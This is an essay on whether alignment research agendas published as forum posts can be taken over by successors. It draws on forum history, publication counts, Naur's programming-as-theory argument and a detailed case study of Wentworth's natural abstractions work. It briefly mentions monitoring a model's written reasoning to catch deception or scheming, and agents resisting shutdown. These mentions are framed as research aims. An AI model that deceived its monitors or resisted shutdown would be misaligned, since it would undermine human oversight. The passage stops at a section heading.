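# Alignment research published as forum posts, and whether others can continue it

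## Alignment agendas and the forums where they are recorded

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers intended. A system can instead pursue a proxy for the intended goal, and the consequences are worse the more capable the system is. *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015), the post that opened one of the field's first dedicated forums to outsiders, sets the aim of developing foundations that would still hold for a machine that solves problems better than its developers do and can modify itself or build successors.

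Alignment researchers group their work into agendas, which are research programmes with a stated problem, a proposed way to solve it and a list of next steps. Arb Research, a group that publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, sorted the work of 2025 into roughly 70 agendas. A typical entry lists the problem, a "theory of change" (why success would make AI safer) and some of the people involved. One agenda is to monitor a language model's written reasoning. People or other models read the reasoning that the model writes while working out an answer, to catch deception or scheming before it does harm. This works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model really reaches its answer. Training could break that link, so an obvious next step is to test whether it holds. Arb Research offers the review partly to help readers find out whom to ask for more information.

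According to the review's *Methodology* page, an agenda may be held together by shared methods, shared aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and some very large agendas have no leader. Succession is a problem only for an agenda with an originator, the person or small group who set it out and did most of the early work.

Some originators of alignment agendas are independent researchers, who live on grants or savings and have no job at a university, company or institute. Many of them publish their work as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, rather than as academic papers. It is an open question whether publishing this way makes an agenda harder for someone else to take over once the originator stops.

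### The two forums

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong, the older site, in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning and decision-making. Technical discussion of AI developed there alongside many other topics. This mixture was awkward for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the mathematical foundations of alignment, because academics it sent to LessWrong wondered why a site with posts on decision theory also discussed polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. So MIRI set up a separate forum. Anybody could read it, but according to *Welcome!*, its first announcement, only people with an invitation could post or comment. Many of the early users came from a closed email group on decision theory, so outsiders could not read part of the earliest discussion.

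The site opened to more contributors in March 2015 as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) tied it to the problems in MIRI's technical agenda. These included logical uncertainty (how a reasoner should treat mathematical claims it has neither proved nor disproved) and corrigibility (how to build a system that does not resist correction). General machine learning was off-topic.

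*Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, from July 2018, gives three reasons for replacing the site: it had become hard to maintain, it was hard for newcomers to enter, and its scope looked narrow. The post treats agent foundations as one of several paradigms whose researchers ought to be in contact. The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) wrote that the team had worked with MIRI to import everything from the old forum and forward its web addresses. The people who run the forums have therefore taken some trouble to preserve their records.

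The Alignment Forum and LessWrong share a database but have different posting rules. According to the forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the Alignment Forum had about 50 to 100 full members in 2021. Working on alignment professionally does not guarantee membership. Members can post and comment without review, and they can promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Everyone else can post on LessWrong, where their work may be promoted, or, since August 2021, submit a piece directly to the Alignment Forum and wait for a decision.

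Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. LessWrong displays one score that combines both sites and another for Alignment Forum karma alone. Any LessWrong user can comment on the LessWrong copy of a post, but the Alignment Forum shows only comments by its members and comments that someone has promoted, so the fuller discussion is on LessWrong.

Authors can also put posts in a set reading order, called a sequence. The Alignment Forum launched with sequences as its main introduction to the field, including *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI and *Value Learning* by Rohin Shah. One newcomer started with *Embedded Agency* in late 2021 because the FAQ listed it first, but found it a confusing introduction and came to appreciate it only later.

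A preprint is a manuscript in the form of a paper that its authors put on a public server such as arXiv without waiting for peer review. A reviewed paper has also passed referees chosen by a journal or conference, who can ask for changes before they accept it. A forum post need not look like a paper, and criticism comes after publication, in votes and comments. The forum FAQ's rule of thumb is that anything worth raising with a colleague in the lab is welcome. The forum's founders chose this approach deliberately. They thought that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to build a field, but that immediate publication and "distributed rating of quality" now worked better.

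They were surely right about speed. But comments are a weaker check on completeness than peer review, because a referee has agreed to read the whole manuscript and can hold it back until the author answers. Posts are also less fixed than preprints. arXiv keeps the earlier versions of a paper, whereas Habryka told users in the comments on *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* that they could always move a published post back to drafts and could edit the content out of a comment.

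### Who published where in 2022

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, tried to collect the whole alignment literature, including both posts and papers. They copied the posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong in March 2022. For arXiv, they started with a 2020 bibliography and added papers from two other reading lists, a newsletter and their own searches. They collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers, along with blogs, wikis, books and transcripts of talks. They also collected about 28,000 LessWrong posts, but only as a baseline for comparison.

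To group the posts and papers by subject, the team used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects. Many forum posts have no abstract, so for those the team used the first few paragraphs. A clustering algorithm then sorted the items into five groups, which the team named based on who had written the most in each. The last column below adds up the team's article counts for the five most prolific authors in each group. It counts a joint article once for each of those authors, so the percentages are upper limits.

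| Cluster | Items | Mostly on | Top five authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations (formal and conceptual groundwork) | 988 | Alignment Forum | 444 (45%) |
| Value alignment (learning human preferences) | 670 | Alignment Forum | 165 (25%) |
| AI governance | 383 | Alignment Forum | 70 (18%) |
| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | arXiv | 163 (29%) |
| Tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models) | 593 | arXiv | 75 (13%) |

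Most theoretical work was on the forum, while most applied work was on arXiv. Most researchers had fewer than five items, but six had more than 60. In the foundations cluster, Stuart Armstrong had 154, Garrabrant had 95 and Demski had 94.

Forum posts usually had one author and almost never as many as five, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. Kirchner and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this difference. The forum did not let all users list co-authors until 2019, and many may not have known about the feature even then, so some posts that list one author probably had more. They add that long author lists on arXiv may include people who did little of the work.

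The ratio of three posts to one paper is less reliable than the split by subject. The team noticed that their arXiv numbers fell sharply after 2019 and suspected, correctly, that their reading lists were out of date. They trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from papers that alignment papers only cite, and ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section. This added 4,621 papers and left arXiv with about two and a half times as many items as the forum. But given one paper of each kind, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher only about three times in four, so a fair number of the added papers may not be alignment papers. A post can also be just a page of notes, so comparing the number of posts and papers is only a rough guide to where the work is.

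The split by subject comes from the original set, before the team added the new papers. The clusters kept their shape afterward, which is reassuring. However, the cluster sizes in the table are best read as approximate, because they sum to 3,201 and only 2,845 posts and papers went in.

All of this describes early 2022, and nobody appears to have repeated the count across both kinds of venue since. The newer surveys cover papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that the number of AI safety papers accepted by a group of machine learning and ethics venues rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews peer-reviewed research and acknowledges in its limitations section that a complete analysis would have to include LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes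 a database of close to 4,000 papers that its author built by following citations. The author says the database underrepresents blog posts, and has since started to add forum posts using a descendant of the Kirchner dataset that volunteers at StampyAI maintain. Someone working on that dataset replied that the public copy was out of date and that the code did not yet collect comments.

Arb Research searched both arXiv and the Alignment Forum for its 2025 review, but it sorted the results by agenda and gives no totals by venue. It also acknowledges that it mostly captures work on problems "you can write a paper on already", which makes this the wrong sample for comparing venues. The forum's share of all alignment work has probably fallen since 2022 because the reviewed literature has grown so fast. It is unknown whether the forum's share of the theoretical work has fallen too.

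### The argument against forum records

The case against recording an agenda in posts has four premises.

1. Much independent alignment work exists only as a forum record: posts, comments and the notes they link to.
2. Such records scatter or omit what a successor needs, a successor being someone who advances the agenda without the originator's help.
3. Without the originator, nobody can fill the gaps.
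4. Papers with code and formal problem statements would have filled them. (A formal problem statement is exact enough that people who disagree about a problem's importance can still agree on what would solve it.)

So the format makes agendas harder to continue.

The conclusion is a comparison, so it depends heavily on the fourth premise. If the same researcher would have left the same gaps in a paper, the format would not be the cause, even if the first three premises were true.

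The publication counts bear on the first premise, but they support a narrower claim. They count forum posts, which are not necessarily independent work. Garrabrant and Demski were at MIRI, and the FAQ describes the forum's members as researchers at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, together with their collaborators. John Wentworth, who published a guide to getting into independent alignment research in 2021, is the most likely of the prolific forum authors to be independent. The counts also probably miss a good deal of independent work, though nobody knows how much, because researchers without forum membership post on LessWrong, and Kirchner and colleagues counted those posts as part of the baseline rather than as alignment research unless somebody promoted them.

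It is harder still to establish that work is recorded only on a forum. Authors often use the forum to announce or repost something that exists elsewhere, as Kirchner and colleagues point out for blog posts and reports. When the Agent Foundations Forum opened in 2015, *Welcome, new contributors!* listed six research topics, with a MIRI paper for each. For some authors, a post is an early draft of a paper. One contributor to the 2018 beta complained about the equation editor, partly because some of the material would end up in papers and copying out the formulas one at a time was slow. There seems to be no figure for the proportion of posts that become papers.

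The premise that alignment research is published as forum posts looks false for applied work, most of which was on arXiv even in 2022. It is plausible but unproven for theoretical work, since most of the foundations literature was on the forum and at least some of it must never have been published elsewhere. Losing a researcher would also hurt the theoretical agendas most, because up to 45% of the writing in the foundations cluster came from five people.

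## What a successor needs in order to continue an agenda

A successor who wants to use a single theorem needs much less from the record of the originator's work than one who plans to run the whole programme for another five years. A successor might need to do roughly five things, and each depends on a different part of the record.

| What the successor can do | Part of the record that serves it |
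|---|---|
| Restate the problem | Problem statement and definitions |
| Check the results | Proofs, or code and data |
| Know what failed and why | Negative results |
| Choose the next step | Statement of current status |
| Change course when the plan is wrong | Reasons for the bet |

Suppose an originator has spent three years testing whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. To restate the problem, a successor has to know what the originator meant by "reflects". It could mean that the answer changes when somebody edits the reasoning, or that the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer. A model could meet one definition and fail the other, so a successor who guesses wrong could spend a year on a different problem without noticing. To check the results, the successor also needs the originator's code, prompts and data.

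Failures are easier to leave out of a write-up than successes, but they matter to a successor. If the originator tried to train a model to report its reasoning faithfully and then stopped, the successor needs to know whether the method failed or the money ran out. If the money ran out, the method may deserve another try. The successor also needs to know which results the originator still believed at the end and which experiments were half finished. An old to-do list is a poor substitute because it doesn't show which items the originator later did or dropped.

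A successor needs to know why the originator chose an approach in order to decide what to do when circumstances change. Suppose new models stop writing out their reasoning in words. If the originator chose written reasoning because it was the easiest thing to monitor, the successor should look for something else that is easy to monitor. But if the originator chose it because they thought no model could do hard tasks without writing things down, that premise was wrong and the successor should probably stop. The successor can't work out the reason from a to-do list, because the same list would fit either one.

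### Why the reasons are hard to write down

An argument about software suggests that documents are a poor way to pass on this last kind of knowledge. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) claimed that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program handles some part of the world. He called this understanding their theory. He treated the program text and its documentation as secondary, and thought no documentation could fully convey the theory. Programmers who have the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify its design, and see how best to modify the program when demands change.

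Peter Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and another wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The new group got the annotated program text, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the original group, who also reviewed their proposed extensions. In several major cases, the proposals made no use of features that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length, and relied instead on patches that would have ruined the design. The original programmers spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without their advice. About ten years later, a member of the original group learned that the old structure was still visible but that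 haphazard additions had made it useless.

This is an anecdote about one program, and the later programmers may have been worse or busier, so it cannot show how much the advice helped. But it counts against the idea that better documents would solve the problem, because the second group was highly motivated and had about as much documentation as anyone could ask for, and still missed what was in it.

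Naur went further and called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone. He then softened this somewhat, warning that any attempt would take a lot of work and that the new theory might differ from the original. He preferred to let the new team discard the program and solve the problem from scratch. An agenda is probably easier to take over than a program, because a successor can discard half of it and keep the rest, whereas a new theory of a compiler has to fit the existing code. A successor's theory that differs from the originator's might even be better.

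### Other meanings of "legible"

A record is legible to a successor, as the word is used here, if a competent stranger can learn from it the problem, the results, the failures and the next step without asking the author. A record can have several other qualities that are easily confused with legibility and still be of little use to a successor.

*Epistemic Legibility* (Elizabeth van Nostrand, 2022) uses its title phrase to mean how easily a reader can check a text and argue with it. The reader should be able to tell which claims the conclusion depends on and how to verify them. Legibility is separate from correctness. Van Nostrand's example is a figure for English GDP in 1700, given with a named method and a reference to tax records. It is very legible but probably wrong, because she made up the number by hitting her keyboard. "Historically, England was rich" is more likely to be true, but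 it gives a critic little to check or dispute.

Her account also shows how a reader can misjudge a text. James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a history of the earliest states, seemed unusually easy to check when she first read it, but when she tried, she found that Scott had not defined "state" in the preface, the introduction or the first three chapters. She argues that readers who lack the background for a text can still be fairly safe if they know they did not understand it. The danger is that they wrongly think they did, which is most likely when a technical term is also an ordinary English word, like "reflects" in the invented agenda above.

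Epistemic legibility covers most of what a successor needs to restate the problem and check the results, but it does not cover failed attempts or next steps. An author can make a thoroughly checkable case for one result without mentioning the approaches that failed.

An originator may not be able to fully explain why they bet on an agenda. *Limits to Legibility*, a reply to van Nostrand, points out that much expert judgement comes from experience that the expert cannot put into words. A Go grandmaster who played only the moves he could best justify would be a much weaker player. Experts pressed for reasons may invent some that had little to do with their decision. A successor might then refute an invented reason and drop an agenda that the originator had good grounds to pursue. The reply suggests that experts describe the experience behind a judgement instead. An originator might write, "I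 can't fully explain why I expect this to work, but I have tried about twenty similar methods and my hunches were right more than half the time." A successor could not check the hunch from this, but could decide how much weight to give it.

A post can be easy to read and still be hard to assess. Van Nostrand's example is a short, poetic essay on how few words one can use to coordinate thousands of people. She thinks its main claim is obviously true, but the essay contains no evidence or reasoning, so a reader who disagreed would hardly know where to start.

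Reproducibility means that other people can repeat the work and get the same results. This helps a successor check the results, but it is little help in choosing what to do next. Citability requires a stable address, a fixed version and named authors. Forum posts meet these requirements less well than preprints do, but a private notebook that nobody could cite might be exactly what a successor needs.

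A funder has to decide whether a person and a plan are worth the money, often before there are any results. An application can serve that purpose well without describing what went wrong, because most of the work has not happened yet. The funder can also call the applicant with questions, but a successor may not be able to.

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, uses "legible" in the way most likely to cause confusion, because he applies it to problems rather than texts. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while it remains unsolved. They may well go ahead despite an illegible problem, because it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot.

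Dai concludes from this that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value, because solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders cannot see. Making an illegible problem highly legible would then be almost as good as solving it. The argument assumes that leaders would wait for a solution to a problem they could see, which is doubtful if they think a competitor will not wait. Dai also acknowledges a counterargument, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers may have to solve some legible problems first to learn how to solve the less legible ones.

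A problem can be illegible in Dai's sense even when the research on it is recorded well enough for a stranger to continue easily. His follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. A researcher could leave a clear programme of work on that tendency, and a government minister might still see no reason to delay anything. A researcher could also leave only unexplained notes on a danger everyone can see, such as a chatbot that helps people build weapons. But Dai expects problems that leaders cannot see to be harder for researchers and funders to see as well, and so to attract less work. If he is right, agendas on such problems will have fewer potential successors, however good their records are.

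### Whether anyone is left to ask

The case against forum records is also weaker if someone can still fill the gaps after the originator has stopped. How far this is possible depends on why the originator stopped.

An originator who switches to another agenda still works in the field and can probably answer an email. The successor may badly need to know why the originator switched. If the originator came to believe that the approach could not work, their reason is perhaps the most valuable negative result in the programme, and they may never have written it up because they had already moved on. An originator who leaves the field can also answer questions, but their memory will fade and they have less reason to make the effort.

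An originator who joins an employer that limits publication can probably still explain what they published before. But they may not be free to say whether they or their colleagues have since taken the next step or found that it fails, so a successor could spend months repeating work already done in private.

The originator is entirely unavailable only if they have died. Even then, a co-author or regular correspondent may know part of what is missing, but there may not be many such people, since most posts in the 2022 count had a single author.

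A successor can benefit greatly from access to someone who already understands the work. Naur describes a system of about 200,000 lines of code for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who ran particular installations had documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly ran into problems because they misunderstood the documentation. The producer's own fault-finding programmers, some of whom had worked on the system since its design, could easily resolve these problems. But Naur thought a new programmer taking over a program needed more than occasional answers. They needed to work closely with people who already understood it, much as someone learning an instrument needs a teacher. An agenda's originator who answers occasional emails is only a partial substitute for a good record.

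The best time to fill gaps in the record is before the originator leaves. CCSDS, a committee through which space agencies agree on data standards, recommends in *Information Preparation to Enable Long-Term Use* (2024) that projects record background information when responsibility passes from one person or team to another, because each knows things the next may not. The document also explains why projects often fail to do this: people working on hardware may not think to save their design decisions, nobody budgets for the work, and teams unsure what to collect often collect very little. An independent researcher working alone may not hand over anything until they leave the work for good, and may not know in advance when that will be.

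### Three invented agendas

A paper might define a class of agents exactly and prove that no agent in the class will resist being switched off. Suppose the author chose this class because they expected a particular training method to produce such agents, but cut that explanation to make room for the proofs. A successor could restate the theorem, check every line and extend it in many directions, but couldn't tell which extensions the author would have thought important. If developers abandoned the training method, the successor wouldn't realise that the theorem had lost most of its point.

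In a hypothetical sequence of forty forum posts written over three years, the author changes the meaning of a central term in the ninth post and admits it only in a comment on the twelfth, but describes everything they tried and what went wrong each time. A patient reader might need several weeks just to work out what the problem is. They would then know which approaches to avoid, and could probably guess a good deal about the author's reasons from the order in which the author gave those approaches up. This rambling sequence may well be more useful than the rigorous paper to somebody who wants to take over an agenda, though it would be maddening for anyone who only wanted to use one of its results.

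Finally, an agenda may have no successor even if it has a formal problem statement, working code, an honest list of failures and an obvious next step. Competent people may understand it but work on something else because they think the problem is unimportant or cannot get funding for it, and neither reason is a fault in the record. The record's clarity may even put a few people off, because they can see the weak points sooner. Van Nostrand describes a similar "tax on legibility": people argue with clear claims and walk away from unclear ones.

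Whether an agenda found a successor is therefore a poor way to judge its record. Having a successor may not mean that the record is adequate either, since a former collaborator might carry on an agenda largely from memory, even though no stranger could understand what the originator wrote.

### The stranger test

A more direct test is to give the record to a competent reader who has had no contact with the author. The reader writes down the open problem and the next step, and the author says whether the reader has described them correctly.

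Digital archivists have a similar standard. Keitel and Mitcham (2023), in *Defining the Designated Community*, explain that under the main international model for digital archives, material should be "independently understandable". Its intended users must be able to understand and use it without special resources that are not widely available, "including named individuals". An archive therefore has to decide who its intended users are. NASA's space science archive prepares its data for people with a college-level scientific education or the equivalent. The public may also use the data, but the archive does not promise to make it understandable to them. Few archives seem to be this specific. In a quick poll at a 2022 event on the subject, the vast majority of attendees had no definition of their intended users.

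Anyone who runs the stranger test also has to specify the reader and the reading time. For a sequence on the foundations of agency, a competent reader might be someone with graduate-level mathematics who has never used LessWrong. If the reader has been on the forum for ten years, the sequence may pass because they already know the vocabulary. The forty rambling posts might pass if the reader has a month, but would surely fail if they have an afternoon.

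Setting the reader a task is also better than asking whether they understood. The latest edition of the archive standard, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), introduced "preservation objectives" so that archives could test understanding more consistently. *Preservation Objectives*, a documentation page from the software vendor LIBNOVA, defines one as a specific aim that someone can achieve using the information. In the stranger test, the aim is to write a statement that the author will accept. The author's verdict matters because readers are poor judges of their own understanding. One of van Nostrand's signs of an illegible argument is that a reader excitedly tells friends about it and then cannot answer the friends' obvious questions.

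The test can also expose gaps that it does not directly check for. If the reader proposes something the author tried years ago, the author will say so, which shows that a negative result is missing from the record or hard to find. If the author rejects the statement because they have since changed their mind, the record is out of date. The test does not show whether the proofs are right or the code runs, so somebody has to check those separately. It also does not show whether the reader could change course. To test that, one could ask the reader what discovery would make the agenda not worth pursuing, and compare the answer with the author's.

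Naur's second group came close to taking this test when they sent their proposals for review. They failed in several major cases, even though the documentation discussed the facilities they had overlooked. A reader may fail because the author never wrote something down, or because it is in post comments that the reader skipped. The record is not legible to that reader in either case, but the author would have to write new material to fix the first problem and could fix the second by adding a link.

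The author has to judge the answer, so the test should be run before they stop working on the agenda. Afterwards, the best substitute is probably to give the record to two strangers separately and compare what they write. If they disagree about the problem or the next step, the record is probably unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence that the record is clear, because both could have misread it in the same way.

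## How a forum record can be hard to continue

A patient reader can eventually piece together a scattered record, but cannot recover what the author never wrote down. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner found both problems in 2023 when they tried to organise the forum posts that John Wentworth had published over about three years on his natural abstractions agenda. They summarised the agenda, wrote out some of its proofs and listed its gaps in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*.

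### The hypothesis and the telephone theorem

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, small summaries capture most of what matters about complicated systems, and many different minds learn to use the same summaries. A turning gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but a person or a neural network might track only its speed, mass or temperature, not the motion of one particular atom. If AI systems share human concepts, alignment gets easier because people can more easily inspect what a system has learned and direct it toward what they want.

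Wentworth's explanation is redundancy. An observer can estimate the gear's rotation speed from any small patch of it, because the information is in many places, while the velocity of a single atom is only in that atom.

One of his central results, the telephone theorem, concerns a chain of variables M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, as in the game where players whisper a message down a line. M₁ might be the state of the gear, and the later variables the states of things farther and farther away. Let P(M₁ | Mₙ) be the probabilities that an observer who sees only Mₙ should assign to the possible values of M₁. The theorem is that P(M₁ | Mₙ) and P(M₁ | Mₙ₊₁) become practically the same as n grows.

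In outline, the proof is that the information Mₙ carries about M₁ can never increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must settle at some level. Far enough along, each link loses almost none of that information, so Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ must give nearly the same probabilities for M₁. Wentworth took whatever survives the whole chain to be the abstraction.

### What made the posts hard to use

Wentworth's results were spread across many posts, each adding a small piece to the ones before. The most precise statement of the telephone theorem that Chan, Lang and Jenner could find was in a comment. Having to look in a comment thread for a definition or a result is a sign that the record is scattered. The three wrote a reading guide, and suggested episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast interview with Wentworth, to anyone who would rather not read the posts.

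His definition of an abstraction also changed. In the telephone theorem it was the information that survives at a distance. Later he defined it as what an observer could still infer about the variables' starting values after many rounds of resampling, where each round picks one variable at random and redraws it based on all the others. Later still he proposed the smallest variable that, once known, makes all the others independent of one another. He argued only informally that these ideas were closely related. A reader can catch these changes by copying out the definition from each post and comparing them. The post that Chan, Lang and Jenner recommend as a starting point doesn't cover the newer definitions.

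The name of the hypothesis caused similar trouble. One LessWrong critic pointed to systems that had not converged on the same abstractions, and found that defenders did not count this as evidence against the hypothesis. The critic suggested that everyone drop the phrase and discuss what they thought was true about the world. Jenner addressed the problem by breaking the hypothesis into nine narrower claims. One is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so that minds track a gear's speed and its temperature rather than any of the endless possible blends of the two. Wentworth's usual three-part version did not state this explicitly.

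Private vocabulary can also make a forum record hard to continue. If an unfamiliar term links only to other posts on the same forum, a reader with the right training may not recognise an idea they already know. Resampling, for instance, is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard technique in statistics. Wentworth had mentioned the broader family of methods it belongs to, so a statistician would probably have understood. But one LessWrong user who showed forum articles to people in machine learning reported that some couldn't tell whether the work was wrong, because they weren't sure what it meant. This report is second-hand, but another commenter, who worked in mainstream machine learning, also often found LessWrong research harder to follow than academic papers.

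Chan, Lang and Jenner also thought the posts had too few links to earlier research. Machine learning researchers had already asked whether different neural networks learn the same features, and had found mixed evidence. Philosophers had long argued about whether categories such as "tree" reflect real divisions in the world. Often a commenter is the first to point out missing literature. In a comment on the 2023 summary, a physicist explained that his field also had to decide which variables to use when looking for redundant information, and that several researchers required the variables to respect distances in space. His comment would help a successor stuck on that problem.

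Authors can also miss earlier work on the forum itself. *Abstractions are not Natural* was essentially finished before somebody pointed out an earlier post, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, that covered much of the same material.

The unfinished proofs did more direct harm. Wentworth had published reasonably detailed proof sketches for the telephone theorem and one other theorem, but Chan and Lang wrote the first full proofs only about a year and a half later. The posts contained only rudimentary sketches for the claims about redundant information, and the three were not sure that one of those claims could be proved.

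An unfinished proof is most dangerous when later posts cite the result as stronger than it was. Wentworth sometimes cited the telephone theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary", one that takes few numbers to write down. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary, and holds even for a chain that passes on everything. In a later project update, he wrote that only quantities "exactly equal between two parts of the system" can conserve information perfectly. A reader could easily take this to mean that information survives only if neighbouring links agree exactly, when it can also survive if the probabilities differ at every link but get ever closer. The original post had a section on this, but the update's summary of the theorem did not mention it. A successor can look for such discrepancies by comparing the first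 statement of a result with the latest summary of it.

### Work that stopped without a note

Wentworth is still working on natural abstractions, but he has given up parts of the agenda, and his posts did not always make this clear. In May 2022 he set out his best arguments that abstractions lead to a simple class of probability distributions called the exponential family, which includes the bell curve. An update later that year mentioned a proof, which turned out to be wrong. Chan, Lang and Jenner report that he privately told them he thought there was an 80% chance that the claim itself was false. Someone who had started from the posts could have spent months trying to prove a claim that Wentworth no longer believed.

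The usual sign that a line of research has stopped is that the author promises a result in one post, then posts only about other subjects. This is ambiguous, because the author may have failed, may have lost interest, or may just be slow.

Even a late note on why a project failed is useful. Arbital was a website for explaining mathematics and alignment. Its team addressed *What's up with Arbital?* to people who had followed the project since 2015 through "whispers, rumors, and clairvoyant divination". The team admitted communicating badly and explained that the mathematics project had failed because too few people would spend the time to write good explanations. Anyone who wanted to try again would know to find writers first.

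Wentworth also answered several other questions about natural abstractions in conversation. He told the three that he had an unpublished version of the telephone theorem that does not need a chain. He said he was less sure of his formal definitions of redundancy than of most of his other claims. He had also decided against using an established method for measuring shared information, because it deals with small systems and he was interested in very large ones. Readers can recognise such answers by phrases like "John told us" or "based on private communication", but if nobody writes an answer down, readers usually can't tell that it exists.

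Chan, Lang and Jenner restated the agenda and wrote out two proofs largely from public material, though Wentworth also met them to confirm their understanding and saw a draft. They could not have learned from the posts which claims he had since abandoned. If he had been unreachable, a determined reader could probably still have recovered most of the mathematics, but would have had a badly outdated idea of where the agenda stood.

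This matters to people deciding whether to take up an agenda. One of the three later explained that many junior researchers had been excited about natural abstractions, and that some had overestimated the progress made. Correcting that impression was an important reason for writing the summary.

### Wentworth's reply and the later paper

Besides the problems with the record, Chan, Lang and Jenner found gaps in the theory. For example, it measures information without accounting for how a mind encodes it. A code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to break loses no information, but the coded message doesn't help someone who needs the original. So two minds could share an abstraction in this sense and still be unable to understand each other.

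Another gap was that the theorems concern infinite distances, where noise has already erased the interesting abstractions. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy.

The results also depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of some point. Their positions then contain redundant information, because you can tell from either position which side the other particle is on. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that the redundancy disappears in that description.

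Wentworth replied in the comments that he fully agreed about encoding and infinite limits and had recently been working on both. He also basically agreed that some key claims lacked theoretical support, and said he had been "a bit overexcited" when he made one of them. But he thought the local structure of the universe strongly favours some choices of variables over others. One of the three answered that the centre of mass seemed perfectly reasonable too, and that many small local changes of variables can add up to a large one.

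He also defended his informal proofs. He thought finite approximations were the right setting but did not yet know how to handle them, so he had sketched his arguments only with the precision he expected to carry over to that setting. He thought adding more formality before finding the right kind would have been wasted effort. The other person in the discussion had not realised this from the posts, and had got the impression that a large part of the theory was finished.

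That exchange revealed Wentworth's reason for working as he did, which better proofs would not have shown. A successor would need that reason to decide whether to polish the existing proofs or replace them. It became public only because somebody criticised him while he was around to answer. He said he tried to make the things he thought he understood as legible as possible so that others could help, but saw little point in making mistakes easy to find where he already doubted the formalism. That is a sensible way to spend one's own time, but a successor needs to know which parts the author doubted.

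Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later turned some of this work into a paper, *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's hidden variable must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that anyone who knew its value could learn nothing more about X₁ from X₂. Alice's variable is a "natural latent" if X₁ alone is also enough to work out its value, and X₂ alone is too. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from a distant one.

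The main theorem is that Alice can guarantee that Bob's variable determines hers, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The condition is sufficient because all the information X₁ and X₂ share has to go through Bob's variable. Each of them reveals Alice's variable, so Bob's must reveal it too. The condition is necessary because Bob is allowed to use either X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine her variable.

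The theorem also holds approximately, with a bound on the error that doesn't require any quantity to go to infinity. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Someone who saw only the second batch would have, on average, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result.

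| Gap named in 2023 | Wentworth's reply in 2023 | Wentworth and Lorell's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems about infinite limits | Agreed | Repaired, with finite error bounds |
| Proofs missing or only sketched | Too early for full formality | Repaired for natural latents |
| No account of encoding | Agreed, and was working on it | Still open |
| Dependence on the choice of variables | Local structure favours some choices | Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide up what they observe |
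| Few experiments | Ran some small ones for his own information | No experiments, only the calculated coin example |
| Little use of existing research | Not addressed in his comment | Five references |

The paper is much easier to check than the posts were in 2023. The format doesn't account for all of the improvement, since Wentworth also had two more years and a co-author, and had already published posts on natural latents. It also left gaps that a paper might be expected to fill. The paper has only five references, and a referee would probably have asked for more, but this was a preprint.

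Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Arb Research's yearly survey, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the agenda. It lists a recent paper on levels of abstraction that Lang co-wrote. This is only one case, and he may have gone in that direction anyway, but someone who has spent months reconstructing an agenda is an obvious candidate to continue it. One of the three had the impression that people were discussing natural abstractions much less than in 2023, so a better summary did not noticeably draw many people to the agenda.

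### Krueger's moat

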